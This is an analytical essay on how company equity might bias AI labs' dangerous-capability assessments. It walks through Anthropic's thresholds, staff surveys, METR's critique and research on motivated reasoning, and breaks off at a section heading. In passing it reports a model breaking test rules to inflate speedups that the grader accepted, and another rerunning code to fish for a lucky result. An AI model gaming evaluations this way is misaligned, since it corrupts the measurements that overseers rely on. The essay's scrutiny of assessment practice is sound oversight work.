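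Coxon was guessing at executives' motives, and Anthropic says it is trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. But if he is even partly right, the possibility that researchers will leave is one of the few internal checks on these companies, and unvested equity weakens that check because researchers who leave forfeit it. Accounting researchers have looked for a similar effect in other industries by studying whether employees with more stock options are less likely to report fraud. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's posts, so equity does not silence everyone who still has something to lose.

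## Where judgment decides the result of a model assessment

An assessor's stake can affect a finding only where she has some choice about what the finding is. If the biologist's conclusion followed mechanically from a measurement, her shares would not matter unless she committed fraud. Assessments combine measurements that anyone with access to the model could repeat with opinions that nobody outside the company can check. Assessments have come to rely more on those opinions as models have become too capable for the tests. The assessor's discretion makes bias possible, but it is not evidence that any assessment was biased.

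Anthropic publishes long accounts of its reasoning, including the weak points, so its choices are easier to examine than those of a company that publishes less. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, specialist teams tested the model and wrote up their findings, and another internal team criticised the write-up before the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided.

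### Choosing the threats and the tests

An assessment starts with a choice of which harms to cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers sabotage by AI models, automated research and development (R&D), and the production of known and of novel chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out cyberattacks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic explained that it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could do catastrophic harm, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Opus 4.6 then outgrew all the company's cyber tests, but the company had no formal cyber threshold for it to cross. When the omission recurred in August, Mowshowitz called it odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, although he understood the argument. OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left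 it to other company policies. No experiment can show that such a choice is right, and if a threat has no threshold, a model cannot trigger extra precautions by crossing it.

Staff then choose the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real software problems with automatic grading. Anthropic used 45 problems from it that should take a person more than an hour, and set the pass mark at half, or 22.5. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average over ten trials, just under the mark. Anyone with access to the model could rerun that test and get roughly the same number, but only Anthropic can run its internal research tasks.

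Staff also decide when to retire a test. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a set of short computational-biology tests. Two months later, Anthropic left those tasks out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It cited new concerns about how staff had specified and scored them, and said they had played a very limited part in earlier assessments. A flawed test should be dropped, but an outsider cannot tell whether staff would have looked as hard for flaws in a test the model had failed.

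### Deciding how hard to push the model

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions and tools. Much depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. One of Anthropic's tests scores a model by how many times faster it can make a piece of numerical code run. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard scaffold, slightly short of what an expert would reach in 8 hours, and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, well beyond what an expert would reach in 40.

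Pushing a model harder does not always make the result more accurate. When a scaffold kept urging Opus 4.5 to do more, the model often broke the rules of two variants of this test, and the grader did not reject the resulting speedups. Anthropic stopped treating those variants as reliable.

Anthropic limits its discretion by testing several versions of a model and generally counting the best score any of them reached. This rule favours caution, and anyone with the scores could apply it, but it doesn't account for scaffolds that nobody tried. If the biologist stops prompting after a week, while the model is still failing, she has chosen to leave other approaches untried without writing anything false.

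### Setting and moving the threshold

Some thresholds are set by judgment. The pass mark for Anthropic's second suite of research tasks was 0.6, which the suite's designer judged to match the level of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic did not conclude from either score that the model had reached that level, because it treated the mark as conservative, meaning that a lower score would rule the ability out and a higher one called for closer scrutiny. This is a reasonable way to design a test, but when a model passes, people still have to judge whether it has the ability.

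The company can also redefine the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the threshold in its policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy changed this to a model that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. It is much easier to say that a model cannot replace the whole research staff than that it cannot replace one junior researcher.

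The rewriting loosened the threshold in part but broadened it too, since a model can now meet it by accelerating research without replacing anyone. The old threshold also required Anthropic to argue that a model with bad goals would not do serious damage. Anthropic now makes that argument under a separate threshold for sabotage, which it believed several of its past models had already reached.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons after a model arguably met it. In April 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people make such weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making those people more productive in general. It interpreted the phrase to mean a major change in what an attacker could do, such as the change that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring. It found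 that Mythos Preview fell short of that and said it would probably revise the policy.

The version in force since July refers to models that can functionally substitute for scarce human experts. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of this. The new wording describes the danger better, because a good textbook also helps significantly. But the company decided what the new wording meant while it was assessing a model that the old wording could have covered.

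Companies have also chosen caution when they were unsure. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High capability and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for that level. Both companies still released their models, though the safeguards took engineering work and annoyed some users.

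### Asking the company's own staff

Late in 2025, Anthropic could no longer tell from its automated tests whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, so it surveyed its own employees about three successive models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool | 16, including general research and infrastructure staff | 18 |
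| What Anthropic asked | Whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher | Whether, with three months of better tooling, it would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher | Whether it was already such a replacement, or could become one in three months |
| First answers | None said it had crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | 1 already a replacement, 4 gave a 50% chance |
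| Follow-up | None reported | The five who had not answered "unlikely" | None |
| Rule for reading the answers | Set in advance | None | None reported |

Before assessing Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided what results would rule out the ability to automate a junior researcher. Fewer than half the participants had to believe the model could do this, and their median estimate of how much it boosted their productivity had to be below threefold. The median estimate was twofold. Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6, but it expected a model past the threshold to receive many "yes" answers across most or all kinds of work.

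Five of the sixteen participants answered yes about Opus 4.6. Anthropic noted that several of them had contradicted themselves, for example by also doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, so it contacted all five. It reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card then gave the result as 0 of 16 and stated that the company's determination rested "primarily" on this survey. The risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and used this to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was "very low".

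Contradictory answers are a good reason to go back to a respondent, but Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers were alarming. Suppose each of the sixteen respondents had a one-in-five chance of misreading the question, in either direction. About three would have given the wrong answer. If the company corrects only the alarming mistakes, the number of alarming answers can fall but not rise.

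The sample was also small. Even if the sixteen had been chosen at random, five yes answers would be consistent with anywhere from about one in seven to just over half of such staff holding that view.

### METR's review of the survey

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report and found on 8 May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's main concern was the survey. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) gives the fullest account and takes into account corrections that Anthropic was expected to make.

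METR's most telling objection is that the lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, the result would still have been 0 of 16, just as if they had all put it at 0.1 per cent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

Anthropic's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened the questionnaire by telling staff that their answers were one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the threshold, and it put the crucial question in a table with a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that both would make reassuring answers somewhat more likely. It also worried that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It had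 no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

The count was wrong too. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR therefore described the result as fifteen people who put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and one who gave no direct answer. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

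METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. This is a reason to distrust staff surveys, but since the developers overrated AI, it is no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated their model.

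The reviewers raised a problem that a perfect survey would not have fixed. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even if no model had fully automated research. Asking whether a model could replace a researcher would miss this speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. The survey's reassuring answer was therefore probably right, which counts against the idea that the respondents' interests had badly distorted their judgment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic could safely release the model with its existing protections, but that the system for deciding this had broken down.

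The respondents also had little to gain from a reassuring answer. The old threshold required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, plus a written argument about sabotage that Anthropic had decided to prepare anyway. A more serious finding would have added almost nothing to what the company had to do, so the case cannot show how staff would answer when a release depends on their answer.

### From the survey to one person's judgment

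By April 2026 Anthropic had received METR's draft criticisms. It surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview but did not follow up with the five who gave worrying answers. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had the last time. But the procedure used last time could hardly have raised the numbers, so the earlier fall is weak evidence of what a fair follow-up would find.

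The survey was no longer the main basis for the decision. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and described this as a qualitative judgment that the Responsible Scaling Officer had made from talking to employees and watching their work. It admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to explain, so staff illustrated it with examples of failure picked from internal reports. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement. Such examples show that the model makes mistakes no good researcher would make, but not how often it makes them, and a search for failures would find some in any model.

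Anthropic also had evidence that might have supported the opposite conclusion. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model, plotted the scores over time and compared the slope of the line before and after a chosen break. Progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times faster, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break, and the uncertainty was large. The policy's threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress that automation plausibly explains. The estimates fell on both sides of a doubling, and the decision depended on what had caused the speedup.

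Anthropic gave four reasons for ruling out AI as the cause of a doubling:

- The people who made the main advances told interviewers that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.
- The measurement looked backwards, so any acceleration would be due to earlier models.
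- Employees said that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity about fourfold, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major discovery shrank when staff looked into them. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias here, because it had checked only the positive claims.

The productivity argument depends on the *elasticity* of progress with respect to researchers' output. If progress grows in proportion to output raised to a power *e*, then *e* is the elasticity. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further, to about fortyfold, before progress doubled. That implies 40^*e* = 2, so *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold rise in output makes progress only 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast. If *e* were 0.5, the same fourfold rise would double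 the pace. Outsiders can follow this calculation, but an assessor who preferred one answer would have considerable room to choose an elasticity that produced it.

Later assessments followed the same pattern. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave its rating of "low" for automated R&D with noticeably less conviction, because the best tests no longer distinguished models that had reached the threshold from models that hadn't.

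Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, one model with two levels of safeguards, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the model's system card, METR (2026) concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and that full automation of AI research was unlikely, though METR was uncertain about this. METR based its view of the improvement mainly on one test of training a small language model, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, so even the outside assessment relied partly on the opinions of the company's staff. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the company's judgment on automated R&D under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

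### Judging safeguards and wording the conclusion

A company can also find that a model is dangerous but that its safeguards are good enough. It can count how many outside testers get past a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but whether the filter is strong enough is a matter of opinion. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that its protections kept the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", although its bounty programme for finding weaknesses would run on other, generally available models. In August, ai.rud.is reports, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters and retroactively changed its rating for that category to a less favourable one. The original rating had been too favourable, apparently because of an oversight.

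The last choice is how to word the conclusion. In its February system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model was in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin to the threshold, and that the case for ruling out the ability to do a junior researcher's work was more tenuous than for any previous model. Later that month, in the summary of its risk report, Anthropic described the model as "far from" being able to automate the activities that R&D needs. The two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a junior researcher and the second the whole of R&D. But a legislator who read only the summary would not learn how close the first judgment was. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" also leave room for judgment, since two honest assessors could use them for very different probabilities.

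### What would show bias

None of these documents shows that money changed anyone's judgment. A company could look for such an effect by removing the model's name, the date and the pass mark from a set of transcripts, then having employees with equity and equally skilled people without it regrade them. If the employees with equity were consistently more lenient, especially near the pass mark, that would be evidence of bias. It would not prove that equity was the cause, because employees also differ from outsiders in loyalty and in how well they know the model. Comparing employees who hold a lot of equity with those who hold little would help, though early employees hold the most and are often the most experienced.

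Surveys could use the same approach. Someone who did not know the first answers could interview every respondent again, and people without shares could answer the same questions after equal time with the model. The samples would need to be much larger than sixteen. If 30 per cent of shareholders and 50 per cent of the others really believed that a model could replace a junior researcher, a company would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

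An answer to a question about the next three months is a forecast, so a company can later check it against what happened. If assessors wrote down probabilities each time, a few years of releases would show whether they underestimated their employer's models more often than they overestimated them. Anthropic already knows how its staff answered and how much equity each of them holds, so it could compare the two without waiting for an outside body.

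## How a financial stake biases honest judgment

No AI company appears to have published a comparison of its assessors' judgments with their shareholdings. The closest evidence on how money affects honest judgment comes from experiments in psychology and economics, most of which used students, small sums and questions whose right answers the experimenters knew. These experiments concern *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

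### How motivated reasoning works

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two goals that people may have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda, a social psychologist, argued that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. This creates an "illusion of objectivity", because they do not realise that they would have looked for different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion.

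Suppose the biologist with the pathogen test hopes, without quite admitting it, that the model is below the danger level. Her hope could affect which considerations come to mind. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people estimated the chance that a car was green and typically ignored how rare green cars were. When the experimenters asked them to answer as the green car company's lawyer, they remembered to consider the rarity. They were right to consider it, but they thought of it because it helped their case. Similarly, the biologist might remember that a model often looks better in a test than in a real laboratory but overlook that more skilful prompting often helps it, although both are true.

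Hope also affects how hard people question what they find. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although the heavy consumers among them presumably held the same prior opinions about coffee as the women who consumed a lot. In a later study, readers with something to lose from a finding about caffeine listed fewer strengths in the research behind it.

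People can also stop gathering evidence too early. Kunda and a colleague asked people how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the final rankings. Those who expected watching to be hard work believed more strongly that a group of competitions predicts better than a single one, which let them conclude that a small group would be enough. Kunda conceded that they might simply have thought harder and come across a convenient rule. An assessor who wants to finish soon can likewise find reasonable-sounding reasons why one week of prompting is enough.

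Memory can be selective too. After experimenters persuaded people that introversion leads to success, those people recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them faster. The biologist is more exposed to this bias if she writes her summary from memory than if she goes back to the transcripts.

All these effects have limits. The caffeine readers who felt threatened still rated the stronger parts of a study above the weaker parts, and people generally accept unwelcome evidence that they cannot refute. If the model had produced a complete and correct protocol in every trial, the biologist could not call it harmless, however much she hoped it was. She could do so more easily if the results were mixed. Careful thought does not reliably prevent this, since Kunda found that people can examine evidence in depth and still be biased.

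### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

A group of economists and lawyers tested the process with a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and another played the driver. Both read the same material about the accident, and each predicted what a judge had awarded. In one round with 160 students, those playing the motorcyclist predicted $38,953 on average, and those playing the driver predicted $24,426.

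Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer then varied when the students learned their roles, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The lecture slides of Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, set out the design:

- Each student read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the opponent had the same pages.
- A prediction within $5,000 of the judge's actual award, which was $30,560, earned a $1 bonus.
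- The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.
- Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the case. The other half read it and made their predictions first, and learned their roles just before negotiating.

When the students knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclists' predictions exceeded the drivers' by $18,555, and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after making their predictions, the gap was $6,936 and 6 per cent failed to settle. The smaller gap must have been chance, because these students did not yet have a side. Both groups negotiated for the same money, so greed does not explain the difference between them. The students who knew their side had apparently read the same pages differently, while the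 others had already formed an estimate and kept to it.

The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison of the original result with the new data gave most of the weight to no effect. They nonetheless called the replication a success. They also found that the students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect on settlement, which supports the proposed mechanism.

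*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses a field study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they regarded as comparable. Both sides' choices were self-serving. Negotiators have reason to exaggerate, as Autor notes, so their answers may have been tactics rather than beliefs.

### Private judgments with a reward for accuracy

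An assessor's bias could be a tactic or a belief, and the difference is important because a person who privately knows the truth could still tell it when it mattered. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information. The advisers first reported publicly on the company's value, then gave the experimenters private estimates, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value assessed by eight professors of accounting and finance.

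The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million. Even in private, when they had good reason to set aside their side's view, they failed to do so. The advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, and those whose valuations were close to the professors' figure were no more likely to bet than those whose valuations were far off.

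Some of the advisers in this experiment received a flat $9, others earned more when their client got a better price, and others depended on their client for future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even advisers on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from their client's success, took the client's side. Moore and colleagues concluded that accountability to a partisan mattered more than money. But with only 56 advisers, or about nine for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment.

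A further experiment varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes talking with the client about home towns and hobbies. All received a flat fee, and all three groups were biased. Advisers who never met their client leaned towards the client's interest by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Taking a side was evidently enough to bias the advisers, even without friendship or a bonus.

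The same researchers gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but it came from a sentence of instructions. The auditors also had unusual reason to be strict, because the consent form mentioned bias in its title and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that this would reflect badly on them.

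### Money and the order of information

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) studied a commission instead of a lawsuit. They asked advisers to recommend investments to clients, and told some about the commission before they evaluated the investments and others afterwards. Those told beforehand were more likely to recommend the investment that paid them. All the advisers knew about the commission by the time they gave their advice, so wanting the money would not by itself explain the difference.

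Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied this effect with more than 9,000 advisers. Product A paid the client $2 with a probability of 0.6, so it was worth $1.20 on average. Product B paid $2 with a probability of 0.8 if it was good and 0.4 if it was bad, and the two cases were equally likely. The adviser saw one random draw from B and received a $0.15 commission for recommending a particular product. If the draw was $0, the chance that B was good fell from a half to a quarter, and B was then worth $1 on average. An adviser paid to recommend B then had to choose between the commission and the client's interest.

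Advisers who saw the draw before learning about the commission chose the client's interest more often. When the commission and the client's interest agreed, the order made no difference. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia explain this with a model of attention. Suppose that an adviser notices the draw with probability λ, that the draw goes against her commission with probability φ, and that she puts an unwelcome draw out of her mind with probability *p*. If she later finds that she remembers nothing, the chance that she has forgotten something unwelcome is

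(λ*p*φ + (1 − λ)φ) / (λ*p*φ + 1 − λ).

With φ at a half and *p* at 1, this chance is 91 per cent for an adviser who notices nine draws in ten and 67 per cent for one who notices only half, so the inattentive adviser can more plausibly tell herself that there was nothing to remember. Seeing the commission first lowers λ because it draws attention away from the evidence. An assessor with hundreds of transcripts is in a similar position to the inattentive adviser, since she cannot attend to all of them and has an innocent explanation for whatever she misses.

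Many advisers seemed to understand the effect. When choosing the order cost money, 30 per cent paid to see the evidence first and 41 per cent paid to see the commission first. The bias may therefore not be entirely innocent, since some people apparently choose conditions that let them fool themselves. Advisers who preferred to see the evidence first also tended to behave more honestly in a separate task. This suggests that if a company let its assessors choose whether to work blind, those who chose to would mostly be the ones who needed it least.

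### Contrary findings

*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) found that people who owned a good became more optimistic than non-owners after good news about it, but also more pessimistic after bad news. The researchers attributed this to attention, since people watch what they own and give too much weight to the latest signal. An assessor with shares might therefore overreact when the model unexpectedly passes a test, and issue a warning that a disinterested colleague would think premature.

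Earlier studies had found that people respond more to good news than to bad news about their own intelligence or looks. In *Belief Updating* (2021), Kai Barron tested whether the same was true of money and found that it was not. People who stood to gain from one outcome responded about equally to good and bad news, and on average their revised beliefs came close to what probability theory requires. Individuals varied a good deal, but he found no sizeable group who favoured good news.

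Two differences may explain why Barron's result differs from the others. His participants received signals of known reliability, which left little to interpret, whereas the mock lawsuit contained 27 pages of disputed testimony. The beliefs of Barron's participants also had no effect on the outcome, a random draw, so wishful thinking could only make the wait more pleasant. An adviser who persuades herself that B is the better product, by contrast, can collect the commission with a clear conscience. The biologist is more like the adviser, because her conclusion helps decide whether the model goes on sale. Barron's experiment is still good evidence that money does not distort every judgment, and the parts of an assessment that a fixed scoring rule decides probably need less protection.

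### Whether larger stakes produce larger bias

Laboratory experiments have not shown that bias grows in proportion to the money at stake. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes tenfold and a hundredfold and found no significant change in the effect of seeing the commission first. The hundredfold test was weak because it had only 110 advisers, not all of whom faced a conflict. When the researchers reduced the gain from self-deception, only 13 per cent of advisers asked to see the commission first. When they increased the gain, the share who asked did not rise correspondingly.

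They suggest that a larger commission may reduce the inner conflict, so that people who take it have less need to deceive themselves. Moore and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why payment did not matter in their experiment: someone paid to argue a case can tell herself that she did it for the money, so she has no need to believe the case. If so, a very large stake might produce less unconscious bias and more deliberate shading, which would be worse for the public even though it is easier to recognise.

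Rewards for accuracy do not seem to solve the problem either. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for correct answers to standard reasoning problems. The students spent longer on the problems but did little better.

A hundred times 15 cents is $15, and the biologist's hypothetical expected cost of $41,500 is more than 2,700 times that. No experiment has used stakes close to $41,500. The effect could be larger at that scale, or it could already have levelled off at a few dollars. If it levels off, halving an assessor's shares would barely reduce her bias, while removing them entirely might reduce it more.

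Expertise does not reliably prevent this bias. Forensic psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave defendants higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, although the case facts were the same. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article that cites this result, also describes law students who were randomly assigned sides in mock appeals and came to think that the evidence and the morality of the case strongly supported their side. Stark and Milyavsky, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that earlier research found practising lawyers prone to similar self-serving judgments.

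Assessors differ from all these groups in ways that could weaken the effect. They have weeks to reach a judgment, while the advisers had minutes. Their colleagues read their drafts, and many took the job because they worry about AI. But they hold their jobs for years, which could strengthen the effect compared with a laboratory role that lasts an hour. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them.

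### Introspection as a defence

Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic also started an argument about whether employees can tell if their shares influence them. An Anthropic employee who held equity, and had pledged half of it to charity, replied that it did not noticeably affect internal advocacy for things that would cost the company money, and could not remember ever thinking about it in that setting. Social surroundings seemed to the employee a much larger source of distortion, with the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco having, at a guess, at least ten times the effect. Another commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that there is none.

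In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described several common biases to Stanford students, who on average rated themselves less prone to them than the typical American. In a follow-up, people who had just rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do so, and most still insisted that their ratings were accurate or even too modest. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler traced the blind spot partly to people looking inward for signs of bias in themselves while judging others by what they do. People find few signs of motivated reasoning in themselves because it feels like thinking the problem through.

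Participants in the experiments described above also seemed to underestimate their own bias. Advisers to the buyers in the valuation study acknowledged some bias but estimated that their role had lowered their private valuation by $130,000, when it was in fact $4.2 million below the professors'. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that warning students in the mock lawsuit about self-serving bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

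Doctors have shown the same pattern over gifts from drug companies. *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), by Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, surveyed 105 trainee physicians. Of these, 61 per cent said that the industry's promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought that other physicians were equally unaffected. Both answers cannot be true of the profession, though the survey alone does not show whether the trainees underestimated the influence on themselves or overestimated it on others. According to a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues began a related study after hearing doctors object to a hospital's conflict-of-interest policy and wondering whether the objections would seem ridiculous in a different field. They found motivated bias in how physicians judged such policies, and a similar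 but stronger pattern among financial planners.

None of this shows that the Anthropic employee was biased. Because of the blind spot, a person's sincere denial of bias is not evidence either way. The employee also gave evidence that did not depend on introspection, observing that someone influenced by equity would put much more effort into reducing tax. This is reasonable evidence against a conscious interest in money, but weaker evidence against a small bias in how a person reads an ambiguous transcript, which can occur without any interest in tax planning.

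The employee's claim about social surroundings has better experimental support. Advisers paid a flat fee became partisan with no financial reason to, and so did the mock-appeal students. An assessor paid entirely in cash would still have an employer, a team and friends who had spent a year on the model. But financial and social influences can act together, and owning part of the company may strengthen an assessor's sense of being on its side. Another commenter accepted that friends and colleagues might distort judgment more than equity would, and concluded that people in this position should refuse the equity and also plan for the social pressure.

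### Judging the evidence before knowing what depends on it

The mock lawsuit and the commission experiments both suggest that people judge evidence more fairly if they do so before they know which answer benefits them. Similarly, Kunda reports that asking people to be accurate reduced bias only if they were asked before seeing the evidence, and had no effect if they were asked between seeing it and judging it. But the order of work is not enough by itself. In the hiring experiment, some auditors worked out the correct accounting before deciding whether to accept the client's version. This made no difference, but all the auditors already knew who had hired them.

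An employee who owns shares in her company knows before she opens the first transcript that a harmless model is better for their value than a dangerous one. Removing the model's name helps only a little if every transcript comes from the model awaiting release. The company could protect the grading by mixing in transcripts from competitors' models and from models already on sale, so that she could not tell which of her grades mattered to her savings. This would not protect the choice of threats, the decision to stop prompting or the wording of the conclusion, because whoever is responsible for those must know which model is being assessed.

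Babcock and colleagues found a more promising method than warnings for people who cannot avoid knowing their side. They ran the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students and asked half of them, after they had read the case in their roles, to list the weaknesses of their own side. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. An assessor could similarly write out the best argument that the model has crossed the threshold before deciding that it has not. However, the experiment had only 49 pairs, and the experimenters told the students which way people usually err, so some may have adjusted their predictions to match what the experimenters seemed to expect.

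## Evidence from medical research

Medical researchers have looked for the same bias among professionals with real money at stake. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, counts hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s that compared company-funded clinical trials with other trials. Unlike the psychologists, who could assign roles at random, medical researchers cannot randomly assign funding or shares to doctors, so they have to rule out other explanations for any difference they find.

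### Sponsorship and trial results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the other trials favoured the treatment, about 64 per cent of sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

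The findings on harm are much weaker. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent trials reported favourable results on side effects. The ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored trials might be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results. This gap in the evidence is unfortunate because AI assessors judge danger, not benefit.

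### How a well-run trial can mislead

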